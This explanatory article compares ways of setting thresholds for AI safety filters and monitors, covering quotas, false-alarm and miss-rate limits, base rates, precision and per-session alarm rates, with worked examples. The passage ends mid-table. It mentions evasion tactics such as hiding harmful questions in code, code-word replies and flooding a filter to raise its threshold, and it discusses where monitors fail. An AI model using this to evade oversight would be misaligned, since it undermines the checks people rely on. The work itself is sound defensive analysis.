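# Fixed intervention quotas versus fixed error rates for AI safety filters

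## What does it mean to set a filter by a quota or by an error rate?

An AI safety filter is an automated check that runs alongside an AI system and looks for harmful use or behaviour. It gives each request, reply or action a score for how suspicious it looks, and intervenes when the score passes a threshold. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, run these filters over their traffic to keep people from getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also use them to stop AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, from doing things nobody authorised.

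No score separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so a developer has to choose a threshold. One way is to set an intervention quota, which fixes how often the filter may intervene, say on one request in a hundred, whether or not those requests are harmful. Another is to set an error rate, which limits either the share of harmless requests the filter stops or the share of harmful ones it lets through. The two methods can give almost the same threshold today but different thresholds later if harmful requests become more common.

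### Scores, thresholds and interventions

Filters produce scores in different ways, but setting a threshold depends only on the order in which the score ranks items, not on its scale or direction. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations while the model works. The probe produces a score between 0 and 1 at every token (a word or piece of a word) and flags the conversation at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), monitors read the conversation from outside and rate it for suspicion from 1 to 10. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) scores how safe a text looks, so its alarm goes off when the score falls below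 the threshold.

It matters what counts as one item. A filter that checks every token and flags at the first high score in effect scores the whole conversation by its highest-scoring token, so a long conversation has more chances to be flagged than a short one. Published figures sometimes mix units. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold to flag at most 5% of benign traces, which are whole recorded sessions, but then counted the harmful chunks it caught, where a chunk is one request, action or explanation within a session. Pramod and colleagues also consider timing, counting a catch as timely only if the first flag falls between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm, since a flag raised after stolen data has been sent out is little use.

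Some interventions are more severe than others. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models, and according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, most flagged requests can go to a less capable model for an answer. The filter blocks requests that try to extract the model's reasoning, without sending them to another model.

Other filters ask the user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that when the monitor on its Astra model pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review the action before it continues, while on the developer interface the task stops. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks its coding agent's risky actions one at a time. If the classifier blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent cannot make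 progress, the program returns to asking the user for approval. A filter can also send flagged items to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff review accounts and conversations that its automated systems flag, reading the surrounding context before deciding whether to ban anyone.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Each item is either harmful or harmless, and the filter either flags it or lets it pass. This gives four possible outcomes, and a letter stands for the number of items in each.

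| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | caught (a) | missed (b) | a + b |
| Harmless | false alarm (c) | rightly passed (d) | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | N |

False alarms can look absurd to users. The Understanding AI newsletter article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" once made Fable 5 hand over to a weaker model.

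*NEXUS* (2026) presents a filter for AI agents that use software tools. The filter judges an agent's plan before the agent acts, and can allow it, ask for confirmation, send it back for revision or block it. On a synthetic test set of 128 plans, it caught 97 of 103 unsafe plans and allowed 24 of 25 safe ones. These counts are enough to calculate the rates that matter for setting a threshold.

| Rate | Meaning | Formula | *NEXUS* test |
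|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | share of all items flagged | (a + c) / N | 98 / 128 = 77% |
| False-alarm rate | share of harmless items flagged | c / (c + d) | 1 / 25 = 4% |
| Miss rate | share of harmful items not flagged | b / (a + b) | 6 / 103 = 5.8% |
| Catch rate | one minus the miss rate | a / (a + b) | 97 / 103 = 94.2% |
| Base rate | share of all items that are harmful | (a + b) / N | 103 / 128 = 80% |
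| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | a / (a + c) | 97 / 98 = 99% |

The denominators are where people go wrong. The false-alarm rate uses only the harmless row of the outcome table and the miss rate only the harmful row, so neither changes merely because harmful items become more or less common. The intervention rate and precision draw on both rows:

intervention rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

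precision = base rate × catch rate ÷ intervention rate

*StepShield* (2026), a study of detectors that catch agents going off-task in harmful ways, works through this calculation for a detector that uses a language model as judge. The detector flags 95.4% of harmful cases (its catch rate) and 5.6% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate), and 8.1% of the test cases are harmful. Precision is 0.954 × 0.081 divided by (0.954 × 0.081 + 0.056 × 0.919), or about 60%. Both rates are close to those in the *NEXUS* test, where precision was 99%. Nearly all of the difference in precision comes from the base rate, which is 80% in the *NEXUS* test set and 8.1% in the *StepShield* one.

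If "harmless" is the null hypothesis, statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a miss a type II error. Schirmer and colleagues follow this convention, but not everyone does. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, labels the rare class 0 and defines type I error as misclassifying a member of it. Under that definition, a safety filter's type I error is a miss, because the harmful class is the rare one.

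### The curve of catch rate against false-alarm rate

An artificial example shows what happens as the threshold moves. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0, and the scores of harmful requests follow one with mean 3. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

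Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With the threshold at t, the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(t). The distribution of harmful scores is shifted up by three units, so the catch rate is 1 − Φ(t − 3). Multiplying the false-alarm rate by 999,900 and the catch rate by 100 gives the daily counts of false alarms and catches.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Harmless flagged | Harmful caught |
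|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 97.7% | 158,639 | 98 |
| 2 | 2.28% | 84.1% | 22,748 | 84 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 50.0% | 1,350 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 15.9% | 32 | 16 |

Raising the threshold lowers both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, and no setting improves one without worsening the other. Plotting the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. The name comes from the radar engineers who developed it during the Second World War. *An introduction to ROC analysis* (2006) describes its common use in medical decision making and its later spread to machine learning.

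A filter that flagged items at random would lie on the diagonal of this plot, catching 30% of harmful items if it flagged 30% of harmless ones. A perfect filter would be in the top left corner, catching every harmful item with no false alarms. Some real filters are close to that corner, and others are close to the diagonal. For example, one pattern-matching detector in *StepShield* catches 86% of harmful cases but also flags 78% of harmless ones, which puts it only a little above the diagonal.

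The area under the curve summarizes the whole plot as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter gives 1. In the example the area is about 0.98, which is good but realistic. Pramod and colleagues measured 0.95 for their action-focused monitors on attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and 0.99 on attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation instead of the agent's action reached only 0.52 on the hidden instructions. Real scores rarely follow neat bell curves, though, and two filters with the same area can differ a good deal at the low false-alarm rates where a service has to operate.

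Moving a filter's threshold to catch more bad outputs also raises more false alarms. Catching more at the same false-alarm rate requires a better score. Schirmer and colleagues compared two scores for spotting wrong solutions to mathematics problems. With the false-alarm limit near 30%, the score from a separate model trained to check reasoning steps caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while the score based on the answering model's own word probabilities caught around half.

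In practice, a developer may change both things at once. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology filter that covered a wide safety margin of very likely benign requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later retrained the filter to distinguish benign from dual-use requests more finely, which let it shrink the margin.

### Three rules for picking a point

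Choosing the threshold that makes the fewest total mistakes works badly when harm is rare. In the example, that threshold is about 4.57, the score at which a request is as likely to be harmful as harmless. The filter then raises 2 or 3 false alarms a day and catches about 6 of the 100 harmful requests, so it makes about 97 mistakes, compared with 100 if it were switched off. Feng and colleagues explain that total error is an average of the two error rates weighted by how common each class is, so the rare class has little effect on it. Developers therefore fix one rate and accept whatever values the others take. Each of the three usual rules picks a single point on the curve.

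**Fix the intervention rate.** The developer ranks the traffic by score and flags the top 1%, or whatever the quota allows. This takes no labels at all, since nobody needs to know which requests were harmful in order to find the top hundredth. In the example, a 1% quota means 10,000 flags a day, and the threshold has to satisfy

999,900 × (1 − Φ(t)) + 100 × (1 − Φ(t − 3)) = 10,000

A threshold of 2.326 flags exactly 1% of harmless requests, but the harmful requests it also flags bring the total to 10,074, slightly over the quota of 10,000. Raising the threshold to about 2.329 meets the quota, with a false-alarm rate of 0.993% and a catch rate of 74.9%. The filter then flags about 9,925 harmless requests and about 75 harmful ones.

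To **fix the false-alarm rate**, a developer needs a sample of requests known to be harmless, and sets the threshold so that only the tolerated share of them scores above it. Alfano and colleagues set a 5% limit on benign sessions. Their probe then caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, and a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Using the same limit for both makes the comparison fair. Pramod and colleagues call their 10% cap on the false-alarm rate a "fixed audit budget". This term can mislead, because reviewers have to open every flagged item, including the harmful ones, so a cap on their total workload is a quota. In the running example, a 1% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at 2.326, which flags 9,999 harmless requests and catches 75 harmful ones.

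**Fixing the miss rate** requires a sample of known harmful requests, which are usually much harder to come by than harmless ones. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) treats the miss rate as a filter's safety risk and the share of benign requests that pass as its utility, so a ceiling on that risk is a miss-rate rule. In the example, a filter that misses only 5% of harmful requests needs a threshold 1.645 standard deviations below the mean harmful score, because 5% of any normal distribution lies below that point. The threshold is therefore 3 − 1.645 = 1.355. The filter catches 95 harmful requests, but it also catches about 87,700 harmless ones, because 8.77% of the 999,900 harmless scores lie above 1.355.

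| Rule | Threshold | Intervention rate | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% quota | 2.329 | 1.00% | 75 | 9,925 | 0.75% |
| 1% false-alarm rate | 2.326 | 1.01% | 75 | 9,999 | 0.74% |
| 5% miss rate | 1.355 | 8.78% | 95 | 87,700 | 0.11% |

Going from the 1% quota to the 5% miss rate catches 20 more harmful requests a day but flags nearly 78,000 more harmless ones, or about 3,900 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request does and how the intervention affects people who are wrongly flagged. The 1% quota and the 1% false-alarm rate differ by only 74 flags in a million requests, because only one request in 10,000 is harmful, so nearly everything the filter flags under either rule is harmless.

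## What does each rule assume about how common harm is?

How far a quota and a false-alarm limit can drift apart follows from the formula for the intervention rate. The formula adds the flagged harmful items (base rate × catch rate) to the flagged harmless ones ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate), so it holds for any filter at any threshold, whatever its scores look like. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from both sides leaves the gap between the two rates:

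intervention rate − false-alarm rate = base rate × (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The gap between the two rules' flag rates equals the base rate times the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. That difference cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed the base rate, and the two rules are identical when there is no harm. In the running example, the gap is 0.01% × 0.74, or 74 flags.

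Pramod and colleagues set each threshold using only benign sessions, so their cap on false alarms holds however common misuse is. They describe this cap as an audit budget. Earlier work on AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if the model itself is trying to cause harm, instead capped the share of all sessions sent to reviewers, at 2% in one setup. Pramod and colleagues argue that the two limits coincide in deployment, where misuse is rare and most flagged sessions are benign. But in their benchmark's main set of split-up attacks, 582 of the 1,165 sessions are harmful, so a monitor that flags 10% of benign sessions and 94.3% of harmful ones flags about 52% of all sessions, far more than 10%.

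"Rare" here means rare compared with the quota, so a base rate that hardly matters at a 1% quota can matter a good deal at a very strict one. Suppose the service could make only 100 interventions a day, a quota of 0.01%, and still received 100 harmful requests. The threshold would be about 3.78, and the filter would flag 22 harmful requests and 78 harmless ones. A 0.01% false-alarm limit would put the threshold at 3.72 and flag 124 requests, 24% over the quota.

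### When harm becomes more common

Suppose a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) spreads, and the number of harmful requests rises from 100 to 20,000 out of 1,000,000 a day. The scores for harmful and harmless requests still follow the same bell curves.

| Rule | Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Interventions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
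| 1% quota | 3.114 | 9,100 | 10,900 | 900 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 1% false-alarm rate | 2.326 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 9,800 | 24,800 | 60% |
| 5% miss rate | 1.355 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 86,000 | 105,000 | 18% |

To stay at 10,000 interventions, the quota's threshold has to rise from 2.329 to 3.114. The catch rate drops from 75% to 45%, and the false-alarm rate from about 1% to 0.09%. A better score would catch more, but even a perfect filter would miss half the harmful requests, because there are twice as many of them as permitted interventions. In general, the catch rate under a quota cannot exceed the quota divided by the number of harmful requests. Choosing a quota therefore assumes that the number of harmful requests will stay well below it.

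A quota also makes the way one request is treated depend on what other users send. A request that scores 2.5 is over the threshold on an ordinary day and under it during the jailbreak wave. If the service recalculates its threshold often, an attacker could in principle raise it by sending many obviously harmful requests, then get a less obvious one past the filter.

With the 1% false-alarm limit, the threshold stays the same and the filter still catches 75% of harmful requests, but interventions rise from 10,074 to about 24,800. The increase is entirely in harmful requests, and the number of harmless ones flagged falls slightly. If the intervention is an automatic block, this is probably what the developer wants. If a person reviews each flag, the developer needs about two and a half times as many reviewers, or some flags will go unread.

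The 5% miss limit adds proportionally less work, with interventions rising from about 88,000 to 105,000, because the filter was already flagging so many harmless requests. But the number of harmful requests that get through rises from 5 a day to 1,000, so a fixed miss rate does not cap harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly points out that a 1% failure rate means something very different in a rare category of harm than in a common one. It multiplies each model's rate of failing to refuse by how often that category appears in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and finds that even rough prevalence figures can change how the benchmark scores should be read.

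| Rule | What stays fixed | What moves as harm becomes more common | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention quota | Intervention rate | Threshold, miss rate and precision rise; false-alarm rate falls | Harmful items will stay well below the quota |
| False-alarm limit | Threshold and both error rates | Interventions, missed items and precision rise | The service can handle extra interventions |
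| Miss-rate limit | Threshold and both error rates | Interventions, missed items and precision rise | The same, and that the remaining number of misses is tolerable |

The last two rows are almost alike because fixing either error rate fixes the threshold, which then determines the other error rate. Neither rule needs an estimate of the base rate. Both also make a surge in misuse easy to notice, since the share of traffic flagged under the false-alarm limit rises from 1.01% to 2.48%. Under a quota that share is constant by design, so an operator has to watch the threshold instead.

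### Precision and Axelsson's argument

Bayes' theorem converts the probability of a flag given harm into the probability of harm given a flag:

P(harmful | flagged) = P(flagged | harmful) × P(harmful) ÷ P(flagged)

The vertical bar means "given". With the catch rate, the base rate and the intervention rate on the right, this is the precision formula again. It is often easier to work with the ratio of harmful flags to harmless ones:

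harmful flags ÷ harmless flags = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × catch rate ÷ false-alarm rate

The likelihood ratio is the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the example filter has a likelihood ratio of 75. If there is 1 harmful request for every 9,999 harmless ones, the filter flags 75 harmful requests for every 9,999 harmless ones it flags, a precision of 0.74%. If there is 1 for every 49, it flags about 3 harmful requests for every 2 harmless ones, which is the 60% precision in the table.

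*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) uses the same relation to work out how good a tool for predicting violent crime would have to be. At a base rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio must be at least 99 for half or more of the flags to be correct. COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American courts, has an estimated ratio of 4.3. Its precision is therefore about 47% at the 17.3% base rate in the data, but would be only about 4% at a base rate of 1%.

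*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines this problem in software that searches a network's logs for break-ins. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

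Axelsson then imagined a small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000 records. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches 70% of intrusions, that share falls only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that false alarms should be measured against the expected number of intrusions.

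Axelsson compared this target with published results and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. In the imagined office, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. Axelsson acknowledges that the figure of two intrusions a day is an assumption and that nobody had tested how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. More intrusions a day would loosen the target, but there would have to be far more for a detector that was a thousand times off to meet it.

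A filter with low precision can still be worth using. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 0.1% of harmless interactions. If one interaction in a thousand is an attack, the defence's precision is 47.4%. That may be high enough to justify a phone call confirming a large transfer, but too low to justify blocking routine calls. The paper also suggests checking only at high-value decision points, which raises the base rate of attacks among the interactions checked. A developer can therefore improve precision by choosing where to run a filter, without improving the classifier.

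### Why benchmark precision and F1 mislead

Most benchmarks contain a far higher share of harmful cases than real traffic does, because researchers need enough harmful examples to measure the catch rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases, the harmful share ranged from 16% to 86%, and none of the evaluations varied it.

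Precision measured on such a test set applies only at that set's base rate. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested themselves, a simple statistical model of an agent's tool calls and behavior, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879. At its chosen threshold, it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. About half the test sessions were attacks, so these rates imply a precision of about 80%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, the same rates would give a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for each attack caught.

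The F1 score has the same defect in a less obvious form. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate)

F1 also depends on the base rate because it includes precision. At a threshold of 2.326, the example filter has an F1 of 0.85 on a benchmark that is half harmful and 0.015 on the service's ordinary traffic.

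In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text that a model will read. Their best detector had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data. Its precision would be 89.3% with nine harmless inputs for every attack, but 7.0% with 999. Both figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 75, the same as in the running example.

Choosing a threshold by its F1 score on a benchmark full of attacks makes this worse, because the threshold will be too low for a service that sees few attacks. For the example filter, the threshold with the best F1 on a benchmark where half the requests are harmful is about 1.45. On ordinary traffic, that threshold would flag about 73,500 harmless requests a day to catch 94 harmful ones.

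Choosing a filter by overall accuracy can also mean choosing one that catches less unsafe text at a fixed false-alarm rate. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting models reason before they answered made them more accurate at detecting unsafe text. But with the false-alarm rate held at 1%, reasoning cut one fine-tuned classifier's catch rate from 40.0% to 13.8%.

Twenty years after Axelsson's article, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) still listed the base-rate fallacy among the field's common pitfalls. It listed choosing an unsuitable measure as a separate pitfall, because people can also misread a suitable one. The usual remedy is to report the catch rate at a stated false-alarm rate, then calculate precision for several plausible base rates, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason.

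### A change in harm and a change in harmless traffic

The discussion so far has assumed that only the proportion of harmful requests changes, while the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. In real traffic, those distributions can change too. If a product gains many biology students, or agents start using new tools, the filter may score their harmless activity as more suspicious. With a threshold chosen on old data, the false-alarm rate then rises above its limit, even if the number of harmful requests does not increase.

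In the running example, suppose the mean score of harmless requests rises from 0 to 0.5 and harmful scores stay the same. At the old threshold of 2.326, the false-alarm rate rises to 3.4%, so the filter flags about 34,000 harmless requests a day instead of 10,000. The quota does better here because it raises the threshold to about 2.83, which keeps the false-alarm rate near 1%, though it catches only 57 of the 100 harmful requests.

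| | Harm rises to 2% of requests | Harmless scores rise by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% quota | 10,000 interventions, 45% caught | 10,000 interventions, 57% caught |
| Threshold left at 2.326 | 24,800 interventions, 75% caught | 34,000 interventions, 75% caught |

At a threshold of 2.326, an operator who sees only that there were 34,000 flags cannot tell whether harmless requests have begun to look more suspicious or 3.2% of requests are now harmful. The operator should raise the threshold in the first case and add capacity in the second, but the quota automatically raises the threshold in both.

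The false-alarm rate is an average over many kinds of harmless traffic, so it depends on the mix. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to distinguish from attacks. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless test sessions, which gives an overall false-alarm rate of 19.2%. With the same filter and threshold and a 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

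They also hid tool names from the detector to imitate an agent that uses unfamiliar tools. As the share of recognisable tools fell from 100% to zero, the detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7% at an unchanged threshold. The rate for a second detector, a neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls, rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A variant of this network, trained with some tool names randomly hidden, had a rate between 5.3% and 7.0%, so a developer who foresees a change can sometimes prepare for it.

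Resetting the threshold after the change is harder without labels. For detectors moved to a new type of work, Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled sessions to find the threshold that restored the old alert rate, which in effect imposes a quota. The first detector's average false-alarm rate fell to between 21.7% and 31.2%, depending on the type of work. But when they assumed a 2% attack rate, the neural network caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

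Shire and Kim also found that the false-alarm rate depended on where the harmless examples came from. Their best detector could catch 98.4% of attacks while flagging 1% of the harmless inputs in its usual test data, but it flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts they selected from public collections. The rate was 4.7% for prompts from one collection and 37.0% for those from another. They chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the figures do not estimate the rate on an ordinary service, but they do show that false-alarm rates can differ greatly between populations.

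Moving the threshold did not solve the problem because the detector scored many of these prompts close to the maximum. Training on 419 extra harmless examples written to resemble attacks cut false alarms on similar test prompts from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the prompts from public collections, the rate fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%.

Testing can hide this weakness. Axelsson noticed that when the organisers of a large American military evaluation of intrusion detectors introduced new kinds of attack, detection rates fell sharply but false-alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected that false-alarm rates held steady because the harmless background traffic had not changed between training and testing. Formal guarantees on a false-alarm rate also assume that future harmless items resemble those in the calibration set.

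### Counting actions or sessions

A false-alarm rate also has to state what it counts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for the classifier that checks its coding agent's actions, measured on 10,000 actions from employees' real work. An agent may take many actions in one session. If each harmless action has the same chance α of setting off a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, then the chance of at least one false alarm in K actions is

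1 − (1 − α)^K

If each action has an independent 0.4% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checked actions is 1 − 0.996^100, or 33%. It is 4% for 10 actions and 87% for 500. To keep the chance at 1% for 100 actions, the rate per action would have to be about 0.01%, forty times lower.

*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) gives this formula for independent alarms. It also gives an upper limit on the chance of any false alarm in a session that holds even if alarms aren't independent. That limit is the sum of the chances at each step, which is 40% here. Real false alarms probably cluster, since someone testing a company's network with permission will trigger the classifier repeatedly, while someone editing a web page may never trigger it. Clustering lowers the share of sessions affected but leaves the average at 0.4 false alarms per 100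 actions, so a smaller group of users gets more of them.

Whether 33% is a serious problem depends on what a false alarm does. Anthropic notes that if each one ended the session, even a 0.4% rate would badly affect long tasks. Instead, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way to continue, so a false alarm normally leads to one retry. A rate per action is reasonable for that kind of intervention. But when a filter ends the conversation or suspends the account, people experience the rate per session or per user.

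Schirmer and colleagues apply their false-alarm limit to whole texts, so a safe text counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags it at any point. Pramod and colleagues likewise count any flag on a benign session. A threshold chosen this way already allows for repeated checks, provided future sessions are about as long as those in the calibration set. If sessions become longer, the false-alarm rate per session will rise.

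The unit changes the base rate and catch rate too. If every session has 100 actions and one session in 1,000 contains a single harmful action, the base rate is 0.1% per session but 0.001% per action. More checks also mean more chances to flag a harmful session by accident. With a 0.4% false-alarm rate per action, a filter that recognised nothing harmful would still flag about a third of 100-action sessions, whether harmful or harmless. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* warns that checking more steps without better evidence at each one catches more attacks mainly by raising more false alarms.

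### Estimating the base rate with few labels

A developer who sets a quota needs some idea of the base rate, and so does anyone who wants to predict precision or workload. Hardly any live traffic has labels, but solving the intervention-rate formula for the base rate gives an estimate:

base rate = (intervention rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses it to correct the verdicts of language models that grade other models. The estimator requires only a count of flags in live traffic and the two rates measured on a labelled calibration set.

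Estimating the base rate from the intervention rate works well when harm is fairly common and badly when it is rare. In the running example with 20,000 harmful requests, the filter flags 2.48% of traffic. If the developer believes the false-alarm rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the estimated base rate is 2.1% instead of 2%. With 100 harmful requests, the same error gives 0.145% instead of 0.01%, nearly fifteen times the true rate, and guessing 1.1% gives a negative estimate. Those 100 requests add only 0.0074 percentage points to the intervention rate, and the developer would need about 1.8 million labelled harmless requests to bring the standard error of the false-alarm rate down to that size.

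*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for language models that label content. When violations are rare, the labeller's false alarms cause most of the error, and improving its catch rate helps much less. The paper therefore devotes most of its checking to items confirmed as harmless. It also warns that its correction for these errors goes wrong if the labeller makes more mistakes on risky or widely seen content than on the examples used to measure its error rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* similarly cautions that conversations showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can noticeably change its estimates of how common they are.

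If a filter flags nothing, its flag rate can't be corrected to estimate how common harm is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge that checked conversations with a transaction agent. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, so the estimated defect rate was zero or below, yet human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The paper also warns against mixing units, and describes its own correction for other batches as accurate only to an order of magnitude because it combines a catch rate for patterns of failure with a flag rate for single turns.

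Labelling some of the flagged items is often a better start. Multiplying precision by the intervention rate gives the share of all traffic that is both flagged and harmful, and dividing that share by the catch rate gives the base rate. In the running example, reviewers who labelled 5,000 of the 10,074 flagged requests would find about 37 harmful ones. That suggests about 75 among all the flagged requests, and dividing by a catch rate of 75% gives about 100 harmful requests in all traffic.

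Developers have to review flagged sessions to learn which are harmful, and this takes effort. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from safety monitors on two benchmarks and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% were false, depending on the monitor and benchmark. Sorting by the monitor's score did not cleanly separate the false alarms from the real ones. Safe sessions that the monitor let pass are easier to collect, but they are a biased sample of harmless traffic because they exclude the harmless sessions it flagged. A developer who used only these sessions to measure the false-alarm rate would get zero.

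The catch rate is even harder to measure because it depends on harmful requests that nobody has noticed. Test attacks written by the developer's own staff may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. A more direct check is to also label a random sample of unflagged requests. In the example, only 25 of the 989,926 unflagged requests are harmful, so a sample of 5,000 will most likely contain none. That result would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 0.06%, or roughly 600 missed requests a day. With 75 caught and between zero and 600 missed, the catch rate on live traffic could be anywhere from 11% to 100%.

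## What rates do deployed AI filters run at, and what do the published figures measure?

Measuring an error rate requires labelled examples, which companies rarely have for live traffic. Many of the rates they publish for working filters are therefore intervention rates. Anthropic has published figures for three of its filters. Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A later set of classifiers guards Claude Fable 5, and auto mode checks the actions of the coding agent Claude Code.

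### The 0.38% figure of 2025

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one that screens users' messages and one that screens the model's replies. A language model wrote their training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content that allows, for example, recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers therefore missed about 5% of the attacks that would have worked on the model alone (4.4 ÷ 86).

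Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points when Anthropic added the classifiers to ordinary Claude.ai traffic. People often misquote this increase as the system's total refusal rate. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, it amounts to about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant.

### A cheap first stage and a costly second

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Testers had evaded the 2025 design by scattering a harmful question through harmless-looking computer code, or by getting the model to answer in code words that looked innocent to a classifier reading only the reply. The new classifier reads the reply together with the request, which makes both tricks harder but uses about 50% more computing. To reduce this, the developers split the work into two stages.

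In the final version, a linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. The probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, which takes almost no extra compute because the model has already produced them. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The final score is 55% of the probe's score plus 45% of the classifier's. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

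In an earlier version, the first stage was a small language model that cost about a third as much per exchange as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. Compared with running the second stage on all traffic, the first stage cost about 33% as much and the second about 10%, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total. Replacing the small model with a probe removed most of the first stage's cost. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two tiers, starting with a fast classifier that checks whether the content concerns biology.

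A cascade like this catches a harmful item only if both stages flag it:

cascade catch rate = first-stage catch rate × second-stage catch rate on the harmful items it receives

If the first stage of a two-stage cascade catches 98% of harmful items and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches about 88%. The second stage can remove the first stage's false alarms but can't recover its misses, so the first stage needs a low miss rate but can have a high false-alarm rate.

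The earlier version used a different rule to set each stage's threshold. The developers set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own testing, which is a miss-rate rule. They set the second stage's threshold so that this stage alone would flag 0.1% of the chatbot conversations in WildChat. This works like a quota, but on a reference collection instead of live traffic.

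| System | Added computing (last generation = 100) | Refusal rate on live traffic |
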